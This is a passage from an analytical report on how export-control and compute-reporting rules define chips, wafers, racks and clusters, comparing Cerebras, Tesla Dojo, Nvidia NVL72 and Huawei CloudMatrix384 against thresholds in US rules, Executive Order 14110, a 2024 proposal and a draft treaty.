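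Under this policy, exporters must report an interconnect figure that excludes links within a package. If the tile is a package, every D1 in it would apparently have a reported bandwidth of zero, because even the D1s at the edge connect to the outside through separate input/output dies. The exclusion therefore gives a sensible figure for the tile but a misleading one for each D1.

The controls on whole computers would not have covered Dojo. The D1 has no 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, so any number of D1s has an APP of zero. Tesla would have needed about three full systems close together to reach the supercomputer threshold of 200 petaflops at 32 bits.

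### Whether the die or the tile is the integrated circuit

The control list's definitions support treating the tile as a single integrated circuit, but they don't rule out treating each die as one. The August 2026 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* defines a monolithic integrated circuit as elements formed in or on "a single semiconducting piece of material", and a multichip integrated circuit as two or more monolithic circuits "bonded to a common 'substrate'". The older note that 3A090 cites for examples of integrated circuits includes both types.

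Under these definitions, an uncut Cerebras wafer is one monolithic circuit because it is a single piece of silicon. Each D1 is also a monolithic circuit, but the 25 in a tile appear to form a multichip circuit together. Cutting the wafer therefore has a legal effect, even if the manufacturer later joins the dies so closely that the borders hardly affect software.

It is unclear what counts as the tile's substrate. In many fan-out processes, the carrier is only a temporary support, and the finished dies sit in molded material with wiring on top. The bureau's definition of a substrate probably covers the molded material, because it includes a sheet of base material "on which or within which" integrated circuits can be located, with or without a wiring pattern.

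An exporter might instead call the tile an electronic assembly, so that only the D1 chips inside it would count as integrated circuits. The definition requires an assembly to be "normally capable of being disassembled", which fits the complete module, with its power supply, cooling and connectors, better than it fits the joined dies alone.

The text does not specify which unit takes priority when an integrated circuit contains others. A cautious manufacturer would test both the D1 and the tile and apply for a license if either exceeded the limits. For the hypothetical tile with slow edges, it would have applied for a license in 2022, because the wording counted transfers to other "integrated circuits" and each neighboring D1 is one. A manufacturer could have argued that the tile it sold was a single circuit and that the links between the D1s were internal to it.

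### The end of Dojo and the plan for Dojo3

In July 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised to "double efforts" on Dojo, according to ForkLog. In August 2025 Tesla shut down Dojo and disbanded its team after the technical lead left. Tesla then planned to rely more on Nvidia and AMD for computing power and on Samsung for manufacturing, as reported in *Musk Reboots Tesla’s Dojo Chip With Shift to Space-Based AI* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

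Musk explained that Tesla should not divide its resources between "two quite different AI chip designs". In a post that Dataconomy quotes, he wrote that the company's AI5 and AI6 chips would be excellent for inference and "at least pretty good for training". He also called Dojo an "evolutionary dead end". Dojo's second generation, planned for 2026, never appeared. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk restarts Dojo3 space supercomputer project* reported that Tesla had canceled it midway through development.

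This explanation concerns the cost of maintaining two designs and is not evidence that the tile's packaging failed. SemiAnalysis reported problems with the D1, from its silicon design to power delivery, but TSMC had the tile in production by 2024.

In January 2026 Musk announced that Tesla would resume work on Dojo3 and invited engineers to apply. He wrote that AI6 would serve Tesla's Optimus robots and data centers, while "AI7/Dojo3 will be for space-based AI compute". He did not say in the announcement whether Dojo3 would use tiles like the first Dojo's. The name alone is not evidence that it would, since Musk now treats Dojo3 as a successor to the AI5 and AI6 chips.

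### TSMC's system-on-wafer packaging

TSMC offers this type of packaging to other chip designers as "system-on-wafer". In *Tesla's Dojo 'training tile' in production at TSMC*, Clarke quotes TSMC describing the tile as the first system-on-wafer in production for data centers. According to 3DTested's *TSMC to go 3D with wafer-sized processors*, TSMC introduced the technology in 2020, and Tesla was still its only adopter in 2024.

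The next version will also put high-bandwidth memory on the wafer by combining system-on-wafer with CoWoS, the TSMC technology that places processors and memory side by side in one package. TrendForce's *Fueled by AI Demand, TSMC Targets its System-on-Wafer Manufactured with CoWoS* (2024) gave 2027 as the date for mass production. Zuhair's *TSMC’s Cutting-Edge SoW-X Packaging Set For Mass Production By 2027* reported that TSMC had since named this version SoW-X and kept the 2027 target. TSMC expects it to deliver 40 times the computing power of current CoWoS products. TSMC also planned a 2027 version with memory or logic stacked on top of the wafer.

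SemiWiki reported from TSMC's 2026 symposium that system-on-wafer products could exceed 40 reticles, with 64 stacks of memory. A reticle is the area of one full exposure, 858 square millimeters, so 40 of them would cover three quarters of the area of Cerebras's wafer. Ordinary CoWoS packages are growing too, from 3.3 reticles to more than 14 by 2029. Fourteen reticles is about 12,000 square millimeters, compared with 16,000 for the 25 D1 chips in a Dojo tile, although memory will take up part of the CoWoS package.

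Memory on the wafer would also make a tile with slow external links more practical. Dojo needed fast external links partly because its DRAM was outside the tile. With 64 memory stacks beside the processors, a designer could keep memory and tensor-parallel traffic inside the package and use the external links mainly for data parallelism. Such a product could have less external bandwidth than an A800 but do far more arithmetic than any current GPU. The 2023 test would still cover it because of its TPP, but a new rule that limited only the interconnect bandwidth of each package would not.

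## Nvidia's NVL72 and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384: racks that work as one machine

Cerebras and Tesla build one very large component out of many dies. Nvidia and the Chinese company Huawei instead connect packages of ordinary size with a network fast enough for software to use dozens or hundreds of them almost as one device. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs in one rack, and Huawei's CloudMatrix384 joins 384 processors across 16 racks. A limit on each chip's links works better here than on a wafer, because the fast links run outside the package, where an inspector could measure them. A limit on the links between machines is harder to apply, because "machine" could mean a tray, a rack or a row of racks.

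### Inside the GB200 NVL72

The NVL72 is built from Blackwell packages, each containing two dies of about the largest size a factory can print. A 10 TB/s link joins the dies into "a single, unified GPU", according to Converge Digest. Each compute tray holds four packages and two of Nvidia's Grace CPUs, and the rack holds 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. Nvidia's slides from the 2025 Hot Chips conference show the switch trays in the middle, between groups of ten and eight compute trays, which shortens the longest cables.

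Each GPU has 18 NVLink ports, two connected to each switch tray. Each port carries 100 GB/s in both directions combined, so the GPU has 1.8 TB/s. A switch tray has 144 ports, two for each of the 72 GPUs, so data can get from any GPU to any other through a single tray.

The wiring is a cartridge of copper cables at the back of the rack. NVLink runs at 200 gigabits per second per lane, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300*. Each port therefore needs two lanes in each direction, and the rack's 1,296 GPU ports need 5,184 lanes. Xataka On's *Nvidia's AI Supercomputer Costs $3 Million* gives a consistent figure of more than 5,000 cables, with a total length of almost two miles. ServeTheHome points out that copper uses less power than optical links and is more reliable. But it only works over short distances, so Nvidia packs the GPUs tightly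 and cools them with liquid. The whole rack draws about 120 kilowatts.

### NVLink and the network outside the rack

A GB200 GPU communicates outside its rack through a 400-gigabit-per-second network adapter. That is 50 GB/s in each direction, or 100 GB/s in both, compared with 1,800 GB/s in both for NVLink. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* that the next version, Blackwell Ultra, would double the network speed. The table gives all figures per GPU, with both directions combined.

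| | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 1,800 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 3,000 GB/s |
| Network outside the rack | 100 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| Ratio | 18 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |

External networks are catching up with the links inside servers. A Rubin GPU now has more bandwidth to the rest of the data center than an H800 had to the other GPUs in its server (400 GB/s). A fixed bandwidth threshold that separated internal from external links in 2022 would therefore misclassify the external links of 2026 as internal.

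*Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Nvidia had quietly edited its Rubin specification sheet that autumn. The edit explains why Nvidia's documents give two NVLink speeds for Rubin. It also raised the rack's network total from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. The revision does not affect any threshold discussed so far, but a company that had designed a product to fall just under a limit would not know whether it did until the specifications were final.

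### Why a rack is a different problem from a wafer

A Blackwell GPU has three times the 600 GB/s of the 2022 export rule in NVLink alone, and a Rubin has five times as much. Unlike Cerebras's WSE-2, an NVL72 could not have escaped that rule, whichever part of it an official had treated as the chip:

| Unit | TPP | Links that leave the unit, both directions |
|---|---|---|
| One die | 20,000 | 10,950 GB/s |
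| Package (one GPU) | 40,000 | 1,900 GB/s |
| Compute tray (4 GPUs) | 160,000 | 7,600 GB/s |
| Rack (72 GPUs) | 2,880,000 | 7,200 GB/s |

The TPP figures are based on half of the 80 petaflops of four-bit arithmetic that Nvidia advertises for a tray, because the advertised number assumes sparsity. The links include NVLink and the network but not the connections to the CPUs.

Only the last row leaves room for a design like the wafer. A rack has 72 times the arithmetic of a package but less than four times the external bandwidth. If a rule treated the rack as one unit, Nvidia could meet a 600 GB/s limit by fitting the rack with five 400-gigabit adapters instead of 72, for a total of 500 GB/s. Such a rack would be poorly suited to a training cluster, but it could run finished models well. The export rule sets its thresholds per integrated circuit, so this approach would not have worked in 2022.

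The size of a scale-up domain depends on the switches and cables that connect its chips, whereas the factory sets the size of a wafer. Nvidia sells Rubin GPUs in domains of four (the NVL4), eight (the HGX Rubin NVL8) and 72. A limit on interconnect per chip cannot restrict the 72-GPU domain without also restricting the smaller ones, unless Nvidia gives their GPUs different link speeds.

A regulator who cares about domain size might instead limit the links between nodes, the individual computers in a cluster. As with the older US exclusion for backplanes, the result would then depend on whether the tray or the rack counts as the computer. Nvidia calls the compute tray a node, so a GB200 NVL72 has 18 nodes, but elsewhere it says the 72-GPU domain "acts as a single, massive GPU". If a rule allowed 600 GB/s per GPU between nodes, counting each tray as a node would put the system at 1,900 GB/s,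 about three times the limit, while counting the rack as one node would put it at 100 GB/s, well below the limit.

A rule that exempted links inside a rack would treat two nearly identical Nvidia systems differently. Nvidia offered the 72-GPU Blackwell domain in two forms, one with all the GPUs in a single rack and one with 36 GPUs in each of two racks, connected by NVLink cables. The difference in treatment would mostly reflect how much power and cooling the customer's building can supply to one rack.

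### What the number in a product name counts

The 72 in NVL72 is the number of packages in the rack. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company would count dies instead, starting with Rubin. Rubin packages have two dies, like Blackwell's, so the next rack became the Vera Rubin NVL144 although it still held 72 packages. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap* noted that Huang apologized on stage for the change. Patel and colleagues (2025) called it the third rule of "Jensen math", after the use of sparse arithmetic rates and the practice of adding bandwidth in both directions. They joked that AMD could use the same logic to advertise a server with eight MI300X packages as a 64-GPU system, because each package has eight compute dies.

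By January 2026 Nvidia was calling the Rubin rack NVL72 again. Two months later it presented a roadmap that reused the larger numbers for different machines. *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) describes the roadmap in detail.

| Name | In March 2025 | In March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | 72 packages with 144 dies, one rack | 144 packages, one rack |
| NVL576 | 144 packages with 576 dies, one rack | 576 packages, eight racks |
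| NVL1152 | 288 packages with 1,152 dies, one rack (rumored) | 1,152 packages, eight racks |

A cap of 100 GPUs per domain, based on the manufacturer's own count, would have prohibited the Rubin rack in 2025 and allowed it in 2026, even though the hardware did not change. As far as anyone knows, Nvidia had no legal motive, and device counts changed by a factor of two or four for marketing reasons alone. A company trying to stay under a legal threshold would have a stronger reason to choose the convenient number.

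A rule can define a GPU as either a package or a die. Inspectors can see packages, but manufacturers keep putting more in each one. As announced in 2025, Nvidia's Rubin Ultra had four large dies in a row and could do twice as much arithmetic as a Rubin. Counting dies avoids this problem but gives manufacturers a reason to make each die as large as possible, and a Cerebras wafer would count as either one die or 84.

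### Larger domains on Nvidia's roadmap

The Vera Rubin NVL72 is on sale, and Nvidia says production is still ramping up. The company is helping to build a national AI facility in Japan with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, enough for about 380 of these racks. Even very large customers therefore depend on the slower network between racks to connect most pairs of GPUs.

Nvidia has designed a denser rack called Kyber for Rubin Ultra. Its vertical blades plug into a circuit board called a midplane, which replaces the cable cartridge. Data Center Dynamics reported in 2025 that one Kyber rack would consume 600 kilowatts, five times as much as a GB200 NVL72. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions of Kyber, Nvidia went from two GPUs per blade to four. If a rule counted each blade as a node, this change alone would have turned some links between nodes into links within a node.

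The 144-GPU Kyber rack may be delayed from 2027 to 2028 because its midplane is so complex, according to a rumor mentioned in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*. Patel and colleagues (2026) expected a version that joins two Kyber racks with copper to form a domain of 288 GPUs.

To go beyond that, Nvidia needs optical links. Its 576-GPU system uses them to join eight ordinary 72-GPU racks, with copper inside each rack. Patel and colleagues expected only small numbers of these systems, for testing. The 1,152-GPU system, which joins eight Kyber racks, belongs to the Feynman generation that follows Rubin Ultra, and they warned that its design could easily change. Still, the trend toward larger multi-rack systems is clear enough for people drafting rules to plan around. Nvidia's systems had stopped at one rack because copper becomes impractical beyond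 that, even though the fifth-generation NVLink in the GB200 already supported domains of up to 576 GPUs on paper. Huawei's system already extended across multiple racks.

### CloudMatrix384

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of 384 Ascend 910 processors, which Huawei calls neural processing units (NPUs). The system uses the version generally known as the 910C, a package with two identical dies and eight stacks of memory. Most of the authors work for Huawei, so the paper is a good source on the design but not an impartial one on its merits.

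Each server in the CloudMatrix 384 has eight NPUs, four CPUs and seven switch chips. Twelve racks hold four servers each, for a total of 48 servers and 384 NPUs. Four more racks hold only a second layer of switches. Each of a server's seven switch chips has 16 links to this second layer, so the 48 servers have 5,376 links to it. The second layer has 112 switch chips with 48 ports each, also 5,376 in total. The numbers match because Huawei wanted a "non-blocking" network, in which all servers can send at full speed at the same time.

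As a result, it hardly matters to software whether two NPUs share a server. Zuo and colleagues report that traffic between servers has less than 3 percent lower bandwidth and takes less than a microsecond longer than traffic within a server. On a conventional cluster, traffic between eight-GPU servers loses most of its bandwidth. Huawei calls its network for this traffic the Unified Bus. A second, slower network connects one CloudMatrix384 to another, and a third connects it to the rest of the data center.

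The word "node" is ambiguous here, as it is in Nvidia's documents, even within a single paper. Zuo and colleagues call each eight-NPU server a node and the whole system a "supernode", and write that it functions as one large "logical node". A definition based on racks would also be misleading, because it would make NVLink internal to an NVL72 but the Unified Bus external to each CloudMatrix rack, although the two networks do the same work.

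### How a large domain makes up for weaker chips

Huawei can't obtain the most advanced manufacturing, and its processors are slower than Nvidia's. Zuo and colleagues processed 6,688 tokens per second on each NPU, which they report as 4.45 tokens per second for every trillion operations per second of capacity. Dividing the first figure by the second gives each NPU a capacity of about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 12,000. That is two and a half times the US threshold of 4,800 but less than a third of a Blackwell GPU's score.

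The table relies on an estimate for the links. Each package has 14 transceivers on the Unified Bus, seven per die. If each ran at 224 gigabits per second, the raw speed of the transceivers Nvidia uses, together they would carry about 390 GB/s in each direction.

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix384 | CloudMatrix384 relative to NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 72 | 384 | 5.3 times |
| 8-bit operations per second, one package (dense) | 5 quadrillion | 1.5 quadrillion | 0.3 times |
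| 8-bit operations per second, whole system (dense) | 360 quadrillion | 577 quadrillion | 1.6 times |
| Scale-up links, one package, both directions | 1.8 TB/s | 0.78 TB/s (estimate) | 0.4 times |
| Scale-up links, whole system, both directions | 130 TB/s | 300 TB/s (estimate) | 2.3 times |

Huawei's system beats Nvidia's on every total because it has five times as many chips, although each Huawei package is worse on every figure. Those totals are useful because the Unified Bus network lets a single model use all the chips, which makes Huawei's the stronger machine for work that needs constant communication. Tao (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, writes that Chinese chips trail the best foreign ones by as much as eight to ten years on some measures, and that Huawei uses systems engineering to make up for what it cannot achieve in a single chip.

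CloudMatrix384 takes up more space and uses more electricity than an NVL72, which fits in one rack and draws about a third of a kilowatt per quadrillion operations per second. To be equally efficient, CloudMatrix384 would have to run on 192 kilowatts, or 500 watts per package, including each package's share of the CPUs, switches and optical links. Chips made with older manufacturing processes generally need more energy per operation, so the real figure is probably far higher. The extra power use matters less in a country with plenty of electricity and few advanced chips.

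The comparison complicates any rule on interconnect, because which system the rule restricts more depends on what it caps. If the estimate is right, a cap of 600 GB/s per package would remove less than a quarter of Huawei's link bandwidth but two thirds of Nvidia's. A cap of 100 packages per domain would not affect the NVL72 but would split CloudMatrix384 into four domains.

### The Atlas 950 and what Huawei has delivered

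Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had more than 1,000 systems of the CloudMatrix384 generation, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At 384 packages each, that would be more than 384,000 NPUs.

Its successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is built from the newer Ascend 950. Huawei first displayed it publicly at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to Li (2026) in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*. The system on show had 1,024 NPUs in 16 compute cabinets of 64 each, and the largest possible system has 8,192, according to Tao. Huawei uses electrical links inside the cabinets and optical ones between them.

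Tao's figure of one exaflop of 8-bit arithmetic fits the 1,024-NPU version, at about one petaflop per NPU. That is less than the older Ascend 910 package achieves with 8-bit integers, so if these figures are comparable, Huawei got its larger total entirely from a larger domain.

TechNode reported that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use by September. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gave September 30 as the start of the cloud service in China. Overseas customers have been able to use it since November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026), so foreign companies can rent time on a cluster instead of buying one. These reports don't establish that anyone is running the full 8,192 chips, which is a design maximum and eight times the size of the machine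 Huawei displayed.

Huawei has also announced the Atlas 960E, with up to 4,096 NPUs and eight exaflops of 8-bit arithmetic. TechNode reports that the first version of the system's chip is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the second in the third quarter. A full Atlas 950 would have about the same 8-bit performance but twice as many NPUs, so a cap on the number of processors would restrict the older system more.

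The 960E also gives an idea of how much power optical links use at this scale. It uses near-packaged optics, which place the parts that convert electrical signals into light right beside the chips. Huawei (2026) says that 5,500 of these units replace 48,000 conventional optical modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, which is more than four GB200 NVL72 racks use together. (TechNode reports 40,000 modules, but 48,000 fits better with the 7.2 terabits per second that Huawei gives for each new unit.) Reducing this power overhead eases the main practical obstacle to very large domains.

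### Gains in inference

Large domains help most with mixture-of-experts models. These divide most of their parameters among many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, uses eight of 256 experts per token in each mixture-of-experts layer. When the experts are on different chips, each token has to travel to eight chips and back dozens of times, once per layer.

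A model with 60 of these layers and a width of 8,192 creates about 12 megabytes of traffic per token if it sends each value as one byte and gets it back as two. A chip that generates 1,900 tokens per second must therefore send about 22 GB/s, which is nearly half the capacity of a 400-gigabit network link but only about 6 percent of an Ascend package's estimated bandwidth on the Unified Bus. A chip eight times as fast would need about 180 GB/s, which the ordinary network could not carry without further upgrades.

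Zuo and colleagues measured R1 on CloudMatrix384. One of their configurations spreads the experts over 320 dies, or 160 packages, with one expert on each die. They compared their results with DeepSeek's published results for its own service on Nvidia H800s, where only eight GPUs share NVLink and a 400-gigabit network connects the servers.

| Tokens per second, one package | Ascend 910 in CloudMatrix384 (measured by Huawei) | H800 in eight-GPU servers (measured by DeepSeek) |
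|---|---|---|
| Reading the user's text | 6,688 | 4,026 |
| Generating the answer | 1,943 | 1,850 |

Huawei's result is impressive because the Ascend has about a quarter less 8-bit arithmetic capacity than the H800. It is unclear how much of the result comes from the domain, since Huawei tested texts of a fixed length while DeepSeek reported on a deployment, and the two companies used different software and number formats. For generating answers, where spreading experts over many chips should matter most, the advantage is only 5 percent per package. Faster answers also reduce throughput, which fell from 1,943 to 538 when Zuo and colleagues cut the time per token from 50 to 15 milliseconds.

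Nvidia advertises much larger gains. It projected that a GB200 NVL72 would run a model with 1.8 trillion parameters 30 times as fast, per GPU, as H100s in eight-GPU servers. The GB200 used 4-bit arithmetic, which is five times as fast as the H100's 8-bit arithmetic. That leaves a factor of six for the larger domain, the faster memory and everything else. The projection also covers only one scenario, with long inputs and a strict limit of 50 milliseconds per token, in which slow links reduce performance the most.

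### Gains in training

Nvidia claims that 32,000 GB200 GPUs train models four times as fast as the same number of H100s. Each GB200 GPU does 8-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so if both systems trained with 8-bit numbers, the domain and all other improvements together account for the remaining factor of 1.6.

A later Nvidia projection allows a rough check, because it compares racks with the same domain size. Nvidia expects Vera Rubin NVL72 racks to need a quarter as many GPUs as GB200 NVL72 racks to train a ten-trillion-parameter model in a month. Rubin's dense four-bit rate is 3.5 times Blackwell's, so faster arithmetic could account for almost all of the gain.

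None of these comparisons changes only the size of the domain, which is what someone designing a cap would need. They suggest that a cap would hurt inference as much as training or more, at least for large mixture-of-experts models and users who want quick answers. That is a problem for proposals to restrict training through interconnect limits while leaving ordinary use alone. A cap would not make either use impossible, since DeepSeek both trains and runs its models on H800s, with eight GPUs to a domain.

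## Cluster definitions based on connection speed: the 2023 US order and a 2025 draft treaty

Most of the export rules described so far apply to one chip or one computer at a time. A government that wants to know who could train a very large model has to find whole clusters, so it needs a way to decide which machines belong together. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the speed of the network between them. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley, California, also has a speed test, but it groups chips in the same place however slow their links are.

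| | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed US rule, 2024 | Draft treaty, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰, dense | More than 16 H100-equivalents of speed or memory |
| Links | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 25 Gbit/s in total |
| Location | One data center | No condition | Being in one place is enough |
| Owner's duty | Report the cluster | Report every quarter | Keep it in a monitored facility |

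### The definition in Executive Order 14110

The order told the Commerce Department to make owners report any "potential large-scale computing cluster", with its location and total computing power. The department was supposed to write the technical conditions itself. Until it did, an interim definition applied, which appears in the Federal Register (2023). A cluster had to meet three conditions:

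1. Its machines are in a single data center.
2. They are "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s".
3. Together they have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI".

"Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster, even without a direct link between A and C. Most pairs of machines in a large cluster communicate only through intermediate switches, so without this word an owner could have argued that they were not connected. One slow link can also split a cluster, because if the only link between B and C is too slow, C is not in the same cluster as A and B.

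A capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second is 100 exaflops, the combined dense 16-bit speed of about 101,000 H100s. The order separately required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster at the capacity threshold would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform that many operations at its peak speed, and about a month at 40 percent of its peak. The two thresholds are therefore reasonably consistent, since a cluster at the capacity threshold could train a reportable model within weeks.

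The wording of the cluster definition mattered more in another part of the order, which called for rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models with possible uses in cyberattacks. The interim test covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the customer used a cluster that met the definition. A foreign customer could therefore have exceeded 10²⁶ operations and still fallen outside the test because the cluster's links were too slow.

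The order does not define "machine" or "data center networking". It does not specify whether the 100 Gbit/s threshold applies to each link or to all of a machine's links combined, which number format to use when counting operations, or whether sparse rates count.

### The 2024 proposal and the end of the order

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would settle some of these questions by counting operations "without sparsity" and counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. The proposal still did not specify a number format.

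The bureau also raised the link speed to more than 300 Gbit/s, without giving a reason. One advantage of the new figure is that no standard Ethernet or InfiniBand link runs at exactly that speed, since standard speeds are figures such as 100, 200 and 400 Gbit/s. The disadvantage is that, if the test applied to each link, a cluster with a 200 Gbit/s network would have met the order's test but not the new one.

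The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, misstates the threshold. It describes the proposal as covering clusters networked "at 300 Gbit/s or faster", but the bureau's wording is "greater than 300 Gbit/s". If link speeds are added up, a machine with three 100-gigabit links would meet the summary's description but not the bureau's.

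A third change dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites analysis suggesting that the largest cloud companies could connect distant sites through unused fiber-optic cables. Suppose a company has two sites with 60 exaflops each and a fast link between them. They are two clusters under the order, each below the threshold, but could be one cluster of 120 exaflops under the proposal. However, the proposal still referred to "data center networking", and a company might have argued that a cable between cities doesn't count.

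Companies would have had to notify the bureau each quarter of clusters they planned to acquire within six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time. Because exceeding the thresholds would have required a report and not triggered a ban, companies had less reason to redesign their networks than Nvidia had to slow the H100's links.

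President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. A second order, published in the Federal Register on January 31, required officials to review all government actions taken under the revoked order. The proposed rule had cited that order as part of its legal authority, along with the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to collect information from industry.

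The White House's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, defines large AI facilities by their electricity needs. A "Data Center Project" is a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data. The order also has a different purpose. Qualifying projects can receive loans, grants and tax incentives, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), so companies have a reason to exceed the threshold.

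A test based on power does not require defining a chip or a link. 100 megawatts would run about 830 GB200 NVL72 racks or 4,000 WSE-3 wafers, not counting cooling and other equipment. But power is only a rough guide to computing capacity, because at dense 16-bit rates the racks would provide about 150 exaflops and the wafers about 63.

### How many wafers and racks reach 10²⁰

The order does not specify a number format, and the choice of format makes a large difference to how many units of each product it takes to reach 10²⁰ operations per second, as the table shows. The table assumes that the GB200 and the WSE-3 are both half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, since the WSE-3's cores can work on twice as many 8-bit numbers at once.

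| Rate | WSE-3 wafers | GB200 NVL72 racks | Vera Rubin NVL72 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 6,400 | 556 | 348 |
| 8-bit, dense | 3,200 | 278 | 80 |
| 4-bit, dense | No figure | 139 | 40 |
| Highest advertised | 800 (16-bit, sparse) | 70 (4-bit, sparse) | 28 (4-bit, sparse) |

The number of Vera Rubin racks ranges from 28 to 348, or about 2,000 to 25,000 GPUs. The 2024 proposal would have removed only the last row, leaving a range of 40 to 348, because it counted a 4-bit operation as much as a 16-bit one. If the bureau had multiplied operations by bit length, as it does for TPP, the 8-bit and 4-bit figures would have been the same for each rack.

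The words "for training AI" might narrow the range. An owner could argue that a four-bit rate is irrelevant if developers use four-bit numbers only to run finished models. The threshold would then depend on current training methods, which change as developers learn to train with shorter numbers. The phrase also leaves unclear whether a cluster counts if its owner only runs finished models. The better reading is that it counts if it could train models at that speed, because the order specifies a theoretical maximum.

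The choice matters for Cerebras's largest CS-3 cluster, which could have met the order's capacity test but would have failed the 2024 test. Cerebras (2024) advertises 256 exaflops for 2,048 systems, more than two and a half times the threshold. The Next Platform identifies this as a 16-bit rate "with sparse data". The dense rate is 32 exaflops, less than a third of the threshold, and doubling it for 8-bit arithmetic gives only 64.

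No Cerebras cluster described earlier is close to that size. Condor Galaxy 3, with 64 systems, reaches 8 exaflops even at the advertised rate. OpenAI's contract is much larger, at 750 megawatts. At 25 kilowatts per wafer, that could power up to 30,000 WSE-3s, with a total dense 16-bit speed of about 470 exaflops. If they were all in one data center, whether the definition covered them would depend on the speed of their links.

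### Links of exactly 100 Gbit/s

A CS-3 has twelve 100-gigabit Ethernet links, which meet the "over 100 Gbit/s" criterion only if their speeds are added together. The table gives the result for each counting method from the earlier sections.

| What counts | Speed for one CS-3 | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link, one direction | 100 Gbit/s | No | No |
| One link, both directions | 200 Gbit/s | Yes | No |
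| All links, one direction | 1,200 Gbit/s | Yes | Yes |
| All links, both directions | 2,400 Gbit/s | Yes | Yes |

The first row is probably the most natural reading. Network engineers name a network after the speed of one link in one direction, so "networking of over 100 Gbit/s" sounds like a network faster than the 100-gigabit class. On that reading, no two CS-3s count as connected, so a cluster of 2,048 is legally 2,048 one-wafer clusters, each with only 1/800 of the threshold capacity, even at the advertised rate.

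There is a good argument for adding up the links. The order was meant to find machines that could train a large model together, and for that the total bandwidth between machines matters more than the speed of each cable. A per-link reading would also have been easy to exploit. The GB200 NVL72 has a 400-gigabit adapter for each GPU, so it exceeds both thresholds on every reading. If the owner instead gave each GPU four 100-gigabit links, the system would need more cables and switch ports but have the same total bandwidth, and no link would exceed 100 Gbit/s. Under the per-link reading, each rack would then be a separate cluster, and any number of racks could be installed side by side without any cluster reaching 10²⁰.

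"Link" is an ambiguous term. A 400-gigabit Ethernet connection typically consists of four or eight parallel lanes, none faster than 100 Gbit/s. The order's definition does not rule out counting each lane separately, though nobody would seriously do so. The 2024 proposal had the same gap. A drafter could close it by specifying the total speed, in one direction, of all links that leave a machine, and by defining "machine".

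The definition of a machine would matter for the NVL72 only if the network between racks were too slow to count. In that case, the rack's 18 compute trays would still form one cluster if the whole rack is a machine, or if each tray is a machine and NVLink counts as data center networking. If each tray is a machine and NVLink does not count, the rack would be 18 separate clusters. This makes little difference at the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, since even a whole GB200 rack reaches only 1.4 percent of that at its highest advertised rate. At a lower threshold, it could determine whether the rack is covered.

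### The draft treaty's definition

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require supervision of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. To enforce this, countries would have to move every "covered chip cluster" into facilities open to inspection.

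A covered chip cluster is "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or accelerator memory. That is 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a TPP of 253,184, or 1,280 GB. Chips count as networked if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are physically in the same place.
- The bandwidth between their separate hosts or chassis adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
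- They are networked to perform workloads together.

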